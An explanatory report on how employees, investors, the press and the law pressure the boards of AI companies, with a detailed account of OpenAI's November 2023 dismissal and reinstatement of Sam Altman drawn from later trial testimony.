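# How Outside Pressure Shapes the Decisions of AI Company Boards

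## What AI company boards decide and how pressure reaches them

A board of directors is legally responsible for a company or nonprofit organisation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the organisation's largest commitments. At the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the board may decide whether to sell a stake to an investor, change the company's legal form or stop the release of a new model. Employees, investors, journalists, campaigners, customers and governments all try to influence those decisions. "Outside pressure" means any such attempt by people who are not on the board, including the company's own staff.

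The subject became prominent in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave the board (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026).

### What a board does and what it leaves to managers

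A company's board oversees the executives who run it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described this arrangement to a jury in 2026 during Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's directors watch over the officers and employees who manage it, and that one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He said dismissal is appropriate if they conclude that the chief executive is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, according to the California local news site Piedmont Exedra. That is a reason for caution about his criticisms of OpenAI, but his account of a board's ordinary work matches what large companies tell their shareholders.

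At Alphabet, Google's parent company, executive officers serve at the board's discretion, and the full board oversees strategy, acquisitions and major litigation, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Meta divides the work similarly, according to its *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Its board has primary responsibility for overseeing strategic risk and the chief executive's succession, while senior managers identify and assess the main risks and report on them. Each board met eight times in 2025. Alphabet's directors set up a Risk and Compliance Committee that October, which met once before the year ended. On that schedule, directors can hardly consider individual products unless managers raise them.

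Boards can delegate even the decision to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. The position at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such questions.

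Directors also depend on managers for most of what they know. Meta's board relies on regular reports from management, along with its internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside advisers. Alphabet's directors can hire their own advisers without management's consent, and its risk committee has full access to the company's records and employees. These rights are useful to a director who already suspects a problem. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, testified in Musk v. Altman that she had thought its structure was built to resist investor pressure. The structure worked only if the organisation's leaders kept the board informed, and by late 2023, she said, directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what the chief executive told them.

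Part-time directors may be unable to evaluate a model themselves, but they can ask whether the chief executive followed the safety review process and told the truth about it. When Schizer testified, Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The allegation is disputed, but Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

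### To whom directors owe their duties

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. Alphabet, for instance, looks for board candidates who can represent the interests of "our shareholders as a whole". Its directors may still refuse a profitable deal or delay a product, but they would normally justify this by the company's long-term interests.

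A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three interests its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. The requirement does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

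The main practical effect of PBC status may be to protect directors. It shields Anthropic's board from lawsuits by investors angry about a safety decision that does not serve shareholder value alone, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage by TechCrunch. But the PBC form only permits directors to weigh the public's interests and does not make them directly accountable to the public for doing so, as Anthropic acknowledged when it explained why it had added a further safeguard. Directors therefore have legal cover if they resist investors, and probably also if they give way to them.

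A nonprofit has no owners and exists to pursue its mission rather than to earn profits for anyone. Schizer describes its directors' duties as care, loyalty and fidelity to that mission. OpenAI Group PBC runs OpenAI's business, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and holds about a quarter of its shares. Many people sit on both boards, so the same director may have to consider a decision first for a charity and then for a business with outside shareholders. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

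### What makes a director independent

An independent director is one who is not an executive and has no material financial or personal tie to the people who manage or control the company. Securities regulators and the stock exchange set the test for listed companies, and the board itself decides who passes. Alphabet's board reviewed transactions between the company and each director and found seven of its ten members independent, all except the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Independent directors can still own shares, and Alphabet requires its directors to own a minimum number. They can also serve for decades, and two of the seven have been on the board since the late 1990s.

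Meta's board counts eleven of its twelve nominees as independent, all except the founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One of the eleven, Peggy Alford, chairs the committee that has sole authority to recommend new directors. From 2017 to 2019 she was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and his wife. Her case suggests that the official test of independence is better at detecting current jobs and payments than friendship, gratitude or shared reputation, the ties that would expose a director to personal pressure. It is not evidence that Alford defers to Zuckerberg.

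Nasdaq also exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group commands most of the votes for directors, from some independence requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its board nominations committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. SpaceX, which acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, also took controlled-company status, and Fortune (2026) noted that this frees Musk from having to appoint a board with an independent majority.

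### Who appoints and removes directors

Directors who defy whoever has the power to remove them may lose their seats. Who holds that power varies considerably among the leading AI companies.

| Company (late 2026) | Who appoints or elects directors | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of seven; shareholders elect three, and the founders cast 50.1% of those votes | The trust, for its four; the founders dominate shareholder votes on the other three |
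| Alphabet | Shareholders, every year; the two founders hold just over half the votes | Shareholders, with or without cause |
| Meta | Shareholders, every year; Zuckerberg controls the vote | Shareholders, at the latest by not re-electing them |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, every year, with one vote per share | Shareholders, at the latest by not re-electing them |
| SpaceX | Holders of high-vote Class B shares elect 51%; all shareholders elect the rest; Musk controls both votes | Class B holders, for their 51%; Musk also dominates the general vote |

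The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders above it, and a nonprofit board like this normally fills its own vacancies. The Anthropic trust can name four directors, but its power over one of them, the "designated" director, is slightly limited. According to 凤凰网, if the trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of the company's staff. Microsoft has the simplest arrangement, with a single class of ordinary shares and no controlling shareholder.

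The SpaceX entry is based on SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and a letter of objection from the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of large shareholders. CII (2026) pointed out that the Class B holders keep their 51% of board seats as long as a single Class B share exists. Only those holders can vote Musk out as chief executive or chairman, and he controls their votes, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it.

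A founder who controls the vote seldom needs to pressure the board, and others who want a different decision have to persuade the founder. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, no investor, customer or group of employees can vote out a majority of the board, so anyone who wants a different decision must change what the directors know or the consequences they face.

### Four ways in which pressure changes a decision

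Pressure can make a board's decision unworkable. An AI company needs specialised staff, very large sums of money and enormous computing power, and the people who provide these can take them elsewhere. Some of them may even be direct competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic was buying computing power from SpaceX under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If a company loses such a supplier, or half its researchers, it may no longer function well enough to carry out the board's decision.

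Pressure can also give a board information it lacked. An employee's memo may describe a safety test that managers never mentioned, or a petition may show that the board was wrong to think an objection was fringe, because it is common among senior engineers. A conscientious director should welcome such information, since it improves the decision whichever option it supports.

Outside pressure can also make it personally harder for a director to hold firm. Hostile coverage, the threat of a lawsuit, the anger of friends and the prospect of lost work all affect the director as an individual, even when they reveal nothing about the merits of the decision and do the company no harm.

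Finally, a court can order a company to act, and a state attorney general, who supervises charities, can attach conditions to a restructuring. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted California's conditions in a memorandum of understanding that secured the Foundation's power to appoint and remove every director of the business.

A single event often works in several of these ways at once. When hundreds of employees sign a letter threatening to resign, they warn of a real loss, tell the board how staff feel and expose each director to public blame. If the board then gives way, observers would like to know which of these moved it, because giving way shows good judgement only when the board is responding to evidence rather than embarrassment.

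### A rule for holding firm

A simple rule helps to keep these apart. Suppose a director cares only about the organisation's mission. Let p be the probability that the company still functions if the board holds firm, V the value to the mission of the board's decision if the company does function, and C the value to the mission of conceding. The director should hold firm when

p × V > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C divided by V.

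The numbers in this example are invented. A board has decided to delay a new model by six months to fix a safety problem. It values the delay at 100 and releasing now at 60, so it should keep the delay as long as it thinks the company has more than a 60% chance of surviving the dispute. At first it puts that chance at 90%, so keeping the delay is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, more than the 60 from releasing now.

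Now a large group of researchers threatens to leave for a competitor, and the directors cut their estimate of p to 50%. Holding firm is now worth 50, so they should concede, even though nobody has shown that the delay was a mistake. But this calculation depends on an accurate estimate of p, and researchers who threaten to resign may not do it. People who want the board to concede have an incentive to make p look small, and directors may have only a weekend to judge whether they are bluffing.

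Information changes V and C. If engineers show that the safety problem is milder than the board believed, the delay might be worth 80 and immediate release 75. With p back at 90%, holding firm is worth 72, less than the 75 from releasing now, so the board should release the model. If instead the problem proves worse and the value of releasing now drops to 30, the board should hold firm even at a 50% chance of survival.

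The rule does not count personal harm to directors. Suppose a director expects damage to their career and reputation that they would privately rate at 40. The mission calculation still gives 90 for resisting and 60 for conceding. A director who quietly subtracts the 40 from the 90 gets 50 and votes to concede. The duty of loyalty forbids that subtraction, but directors may make it anyway, and nobody else can see whether they did. Personal harm can legitimately affect the calculation only if directors expect the strain to drive them out and their successors to reverse the decision, in which case V is lower than it looked.

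Legal compulsion changes which options a board has. An order to release the model rules out delay. A lawsuit that might fail exerts less pressure than it seems to. If the board thinks it has an even chance of losing, and losing would leave it where conceding would have, then holding firm is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 72, still more than the 60 from conceding. Only the cost and disruption of the case itself could make conceding the better choice. The law can also prevent a board from conceding. A board that has promised an attorney general not to give something up cannot be persuaded to give it up, and people who know this have less reason to try.

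The rule assumes that a collapsed company is worth nothing to the mission, which may be too high or too low. If the staff and technology would pass to a less careful competitor, a director might rate collapse at −40. At a 70% chance of survival, that director would hold firm under the simple rule, which gives 70, but concede under the fuller sum, 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−40) = 58. A director who thought the world safer without the company would give collapse a positive value. The rule also covers only one dispute, but boards face many. If a board concedes, staff and investors learn that threats work, so C should account for the authority the board would lose in later disputes.

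### Why it is hard to prove what moved a board

Outsiders cannot see how directors estimate p, V or C. Boards keep their minutes secret, and Aprill complains that the law does not require AI companies "to make very much public", which makes it hard to know how well they are governed. Even the most closely studied case, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, remains in dispute. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, but three years later Stokel-Walker described the precise dynamics as still contested.

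Journalists attribute many decisions to boards that the boards did not make. If OpenAI postpones a model after public criticism, the chief executive most likely made the decision, and the directors may have learned of it afterwards. Such a delay is some evidence of how the company responds to pressure, but very little evidence of whether independent directors can withstand it.

Timing is weak evidence too. A company may have been preparing a concession for months before a protest, or campaigners may have targeted it because they sensed it was about to change. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, for example, shareholders put forward ten proposals, including one for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI. The board opposed all ten and told shareholders that several were unnecessary given work already under way. If Meta later publishes more about its data oversight, the proposal's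 supporters can claim credit, the company can say it had planned the change all along, and outsiders will struggle to tell who is right. Pressure can also succeed without leaving any evidence, when directors drop an idea because they foresee the reaction.

The better evidence comes from documents and sworn testimony. Legal compulsion tends to leave the clearest record, because an official writes down the conditions and the company signs them. Testimony can show what directors knew and feared, although the parties to a lawsuit choose which witnesses to call and what to ask them. Schizer, for example, gave opinions based on facts that Musk's lawyer told him to assume. Where neither documents nor testimony exist, it helps to check whether the concession matches what the protesters demanded, and whether competitors who faced no protest made the same change at about the same time.

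## Staff and investors against the OpenAI board, November 2023

The record of Sam Altman's dismissal is unusually full because most of the participants testified under oath in Musk v. Altman. Lawyers had also made many private messages and emails public by the time the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses were describing events two or more years old, and nearly all of them had their own conduct to defend, so messages sent during the dispute are better evidence than later testimony about it.

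### The dismissal

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. Six people sat on the nonprofit's board: the chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on security and technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier in the year.

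Those departures made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he assembled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three directors, as a disappearing email. Sutskever said Altman would have found a way to stop the discussions if he had learned of them.

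Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting, so four of the six were enough. The board announced its decision at about noon California time on Friday 17 November, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to courtroom notes by the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto, Altman later testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and they answered that it was too late to stop.

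The board had also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned later that day.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew nothing of Sam Altman's dismissal beforehand, although Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI's commercial arm. He thought a director should have called OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He spoke to directors afterwards but still could not get a clear account of their reasons, so his executives had to guess. On Sunday morning Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues in an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026) that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss".

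### The weekend

By Saturday several investors were trying to get Altman reinstated, and The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return. A deadline passed without a deal. Altman's messages partly support The Verge's account, since on Sunday night he asked Murati why the board had "been saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the board also discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over the combined company. He didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He then joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who help lead Anthropic, and recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and remembered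 Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once. Press reports from the time also describe an approach, but in their account Dario Amodei refused to negotiate.

Sutskever's memory is the only detailed account of the merger talks, and his dislike of the merger may have biased his view of who favoured it. But the idea made strategic sense for a board that feared losing its staff, because a merger would have supplied new leaders and several hundred researchers from a company with a similar safety mission. Once it failed, the directors had to find a chief executive who could hold OpenAI together without a merger.

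On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati was already planning to rehire both men, and she and other executives pressed for a new board. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that this would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b".

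The board issued a statement that day calling its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission", and Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name to it. When Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors had explained to her why they thought he could not be chief executive, and they wanted someone new in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, after two other technology executives reportedly turned them down.

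On Sunday night, after two days of pressure from its largest investor and most of its senior managers, the board was still resisting. It had responded by replacing one interim chief executive with another.

### The letter and the deal

Microsoft responded within hours. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Robison, 2023) reported at 3:46 a.m. New York time on Monday that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Nadella announced that Altman would be chief executive of a new Microsoft subsidiary.

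On the same day, OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the board that its directors lacked the competence to oversee the company and had given no evidence for their claims about Altman. They said they would "imminently" leave for the new subsidiary "unless all current board members resign", and they wanted Altman and Brockman back. More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed by the morning, according to Hetzner and Ivanova's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The final count is usually given as 745 of 770, or 97%, though Field puts it above 750.

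Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, having turned against a decision he had helped make three days earlier. Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and he asked, "For real this time?" The other three directors could still outvote Sutskever, so they kept the legal power to hold out even after he signed.

By Tuesday evening the argument had shifted to who would replace the directors. GeekWire, which obtained an unredacted text thread from the trial, reported that Altman proposed a board of three: former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. He told Microsoft's leaders that he disliked the compromise but wrote "i want to save this", and asked whether they could accept it. OpenAI announced an agreement along those lines that night. Toner, McCauley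 and Sutskever left the board.

The directors won some concessions in return. The letter had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct, and he and Brockman lost their board seats, though Altman regained his less than four months later.

### Why the threat to leave was credible

A threat to resign is credible if people would rather leave than stay after the board refuses their demands. Leaving would normally have been a poor choice for most of OpenAI's staff, because they had well-paid jobs on the world's best-known AI product and much of their wealth was tied up in the company.

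Microsoft's offer meant that employees had much less to lose by leaving. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", so even a junior engineer with no other offer could expect a job. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft finished the legal work for the subsidiary within 24 hours. Employees who moved together would also keep their colleagues and chief executive. If Microsoft's offer had fallen through, the best-known researchers would have had other offers. On Monday Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support because she thought it very important that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

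The offer did not settle what would happen to employees' stakes in OpenAI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, citing The Information, wrote that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella that buying out the stakes would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and averages more than $30 million per employee, though the holdings were presumably very unequal. The estimate does not show that Microsoft had agreed to pay.

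The timing of a planned share sale worked against the board. OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their holdings in a tender offer, in which investors buy from existing holders. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that each key employee's units would have been worth more than $10 million, and assumed that the dismissal had ended the planned sale.

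The threat to the planned sale of employee shares to Thrive Capital gave staff a reason to want Altman back and left them with less money to lose by resigning. An engineer who resigned on the Thursday before the dismissal would have given up a payout expected within weeks. By Monday, that payout looked doubtful even for those who stayed. The board could have weakened both effects by persuading Thrive to go ahead under new management, but Thrive wanted Altman back.

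None of this shows that all 745 signatories would have left. Signing a conditional threat is much easier than resigning, and many must have hoped the letter would make resigning unnecessary. But the directors could reasonably have assumed that only half would leave and still expected to lose most of the people who could train a new model.

### How each signature made the next one safer

Signing such a letter alone puts an employee's job at risk, but the risk is very small once 500 colleagues have signed, because no company can dismiss most of its staff. Each employee therefore has a threshold, the number of signatures they need to see before adding their own.

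In a hypothetical company with ten workers, one will sign without waiting for anyone. The second will sign once one other person has, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first worker's signature brings in the second, whose signature brings in the third, until all ten have signed.

If the second worker were slightly more cautious and needed to see two signatures instead of one, nobody would sign after the first worker, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two names. The letter would end with one signature instead of ten, although this group's opinions are almost identical to the first group's.

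A job offer from another company can turn the cautious group's failed protest into a unanimous one without changing anybody's opinion of the board. Suppose the offer makes everyone less afraid of dismissal and lowers each threshold by two. Three workers will now sign without waiting for anyone. Three more will sign after them, another three will sign once there are six names, and then the last worker will sign.

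A prominent first signature can have the same effect. If workers count it as two because it belongs to a senior manager, the cautious group again reaches ten. The recent interim chief executive was listed first on OpenAI's letter, and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman soon signed it too. Employees could also see support building before anyone signed, because hundreds of them had posted hearts and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media over the weekend.

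The example also suggests that a board can learn little from the size of a petition. Even when 97% of the staff sign, not everyone who signs necessarily feels strongly. Near the end, only about 25 people haven't signed and everyone can identify them, so they may sign because refusing has become the riskier choice. But a director who wants to know whether the company will survive can't dismiss reluctant signatures too easily, since someone who signs because everyone else has may well leave for the same reason.

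### What Microsoft and other investors could do

No investor had a vote on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft held a minority stake in the subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, and the investment firms had bought economic rights in it. None of them could call a board meeting, remove a director or require the board to explain itself. According to press reports at the time, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global wanted Altman reinstated, but they could do little more than argue for it and decline to invest again.

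Microsoft's position was stronger because it could hire the staff. It also supplied much of the computing power that OpenAI needed, as the directors surely knew while they were negotiating. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would keep a position in the technology. Nadella testified that "it all just doesn't disappear" and that Microsoft had "agency."

But Microsoft had reasons not to want its plan to hire OpenAI's staff to go ahead. It might have had to pay $25 billion for employees' stakes. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Altman's return left Microsoft with a minority stake and little for antitrust regulators to examine, which might have changed if it had absorbed OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that he was "very worried" about a mass departure because it would have hurt both companies, according to The American Bazaar. Investors were less worried, and Microsoft's value jumped after it hired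 Altman, according to Jones (2023) in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. The offer served Nadella well because Microsoft would keep its partner if the directors gave in and get many of the people it wanted if they refused.

Nadella also pushed for changes to the board. On Monday he said publicly that OpenAI's governance had to change because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The next day he and his colleagues discussed possible directors with Altman by text. Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella admitted in court that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined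 the board four months later.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, and Summers was appointed even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". But Altman was negotiating the terms of his return, and he wanted Microsoft's consent before he agreed to any names. This gave Microsoft an informal say in a charity's board appointments, and its preferences were based partly on its own commercial rivalries. It is unclear whether Microsoft also wanted a board seat. Reports from that weekend said it was seeking one, but Nadella has said it did not want one.

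Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem and that the board needed enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up. An investor would look for maturity, but a charity whose mission was to develop AI safely might also have wanted safety expertise. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors' lack of safety expertise concerned her, according to Piedmont Exedra.

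### Could the company's destruction serve its mission?

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, and that she put it "even more directly than that". The remark soon reached the staff, and the employees who signed the letter accused the board of being willing to destroy the company. Murati similarly told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his hands.

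Toner's remark is easier to defend as a statement about a charity than as one about a business. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its charter committed it to stop competing with another careful project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI had therefore already accepted that its mission might require it to sacrifice the company's interests. Directors who believe that the chief executive cannot be trusted with the technology have to consider whether no OpenAI would be better than one under his control.

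Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the answer would be yes, but that in November 2023 it was "definitely" no. They therefore disagreed about how bad the circumstances were.

The earlier rule for holding firm shows how much Toner's side of the argument had to establish. Suppose again that the board's decision is worth 100 to the mission if the company survives and that conceding is worth 60. After the letter, a director might have put the chance of survival at only 10%. Holding firm would then be the better choice only if

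0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × K > 60

where K is the value to the mission of OpenAI's collapse. The answer is a K of more than about 56. The director would have to think the collapse of OpenAI almost as good for the world as Altman's return.

Some people who fear advanced AI might have accepted OpenAI's collapse on Friday, when it could have scattered the company's researchers and slowed everyone down. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, but it also removed most of what the mission might have gained from their departure. The same researchers would probably have ended up working under Altman again, at a company whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders. For a director who distrusted Altman, that was probably worse than having him back at OpenAI under a new board with an investigation pending.

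### Why the board lost

Loyalty to Altman best explains the first resignations. Brockman, Pachocki and the researchers who left on Friday resigned before Microsoft had offered anything and before there was a letter to sign. Loyalty does not explain all the signatures that followed. Murati had brought Sutskever many of the complaints against Altman, yet she signed first. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted to bring him back (iFeng, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). Sutskever also testified that he signed to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Evidently, someone could sign because they thought only Altman's return would save the company.

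Money must have mattered to many employees, given the size of the sale at risk, but its influence is hard to separate from that of loyalty because both would have led people to sign. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity, which Lightcap's two figures imply was worth about $4 billion. If OpenAI disclosed when each person signed and how much equity they held, outsiders could check whether those with the most to lose signed first. Without that information, it is plausible that some staff abandoned the mission for a payout, but the claim is unproven for the group as a whole.

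The evidence that employees signed out of fear is weaker. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Those calls and the public campaign for Altman's return could have made it uncomfortable for employees to stay neutral. But both women lost their board seats in the revolt, which gave them a motive to doubt that it was sincere. Fear would also explain the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred, because staff had little to fear from Altman's return until it looked likely.

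The board prepared poorly. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. His memo relied heavily on Murati for screenshots and claims, including stories she had heard from others, and he did not check them with the people concerned. One complaint was about an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, but Sutskever admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had also expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, which suggests that nobody had seriously estimated the company's chances of surviving it.

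The complaints had substance. Murati repeated her criticisms under oath in 2026, testifying that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The board probably had a better case than it could present. Murati, its most important witness, was also its interim chief executive, and she did not tell her staff that she had contributed to the decision. Toner testified, according to Field, that Murati had waited to see which side would win and had not realised that her support could decide the matter.

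Better preparation might have changed the outcome. The directors could have found a permanent successor before they acted, told Microsoft a few hours ahead, and got Murati to agree to explain the decision publicly. They kept the plan secret because each of these steps would have increased the risk that Altman heard about it and organised against it. But secrecy helped only until the announcement. After that, the directors needed employees to believe them, and they had given employees almost no information to judge the decision by.

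The order of events suggests that the job offer and the letter were the immediate cause of the board's defeat. The directors resisted investors and executives from Friday to Sunday, then gave way within about two days of Microsoft's announcement. There is little sign that they had changed their minds about Altman, since they still kept him off the board and insisted on an investigation. They seem to have conceded because they no longer expected to have a company to govern. By then they had few supporters because they had prepared poorly, and most employees had a reason to sign the letter, whether loyalty, money or both.

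### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had not held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The day OpenAI published the summary, Taylor announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would join it.

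Many people took the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal as an acquittal, but the review did not establish that the directors were wrong to distrust him. Directors may dismiss a chief executive if they no longer believe what he tells them, even when his conduct falls well short of requiring removal, and the review accepted that the board had the discretion to do so.

OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders cannot tell which of the memo's allegations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #16* that the new directors confined the inquiry to possible criminal conduct and wanted to clear Altman, and calls the investigation "mostly fake". That is a critic's inference about their motives, and the published findings about trust suggest that the lawyers looked at more than crime. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed,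 said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, but had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity. Altman has said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person involved has denied this.

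## News coverage and the contest over the public story

OpenAI's directors published two short statements in the three days after they dismissed Sam Altman, while his supporters talked to journalists and posted on social media throughout. By the time the staff letter circulated on Monday, employees had heard a lot about the directors, but very little of it came from the directors themselves.

News coverage influences a board mainly through the people who read it, since journalists cannot remove directors or reinstate a chief executive themselves. An investor, supplier or regulator may learn of a problem from an article and then use their own power to put pressure on the board. Coverage can also damage directors' reputations, on which their other jobs and board seats depend. People tend to keep believing the first full explanation they hear of a dispute, so directors who explain themselves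 late must persuade them to abandon it.

### The campaign for Altman's return

The board announced the dismissal in a post on OpenAI's website. The directors questioned Altman's candour without giving an example, and wrote that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. According to Lopatto, Altman testified that he had warned them a blog post would throw things into chaos. Field recalls that conspiracy theories spread on X at once. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written after the weekend by a journalist who had interviewed Altman two days before the dismissal, described the board's reasons as no less confusing than they had been on Friday.

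In their second statement, on Sunday, the directors were a little more precise, though they again gave no example. They said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, which explained why his candour mattered.

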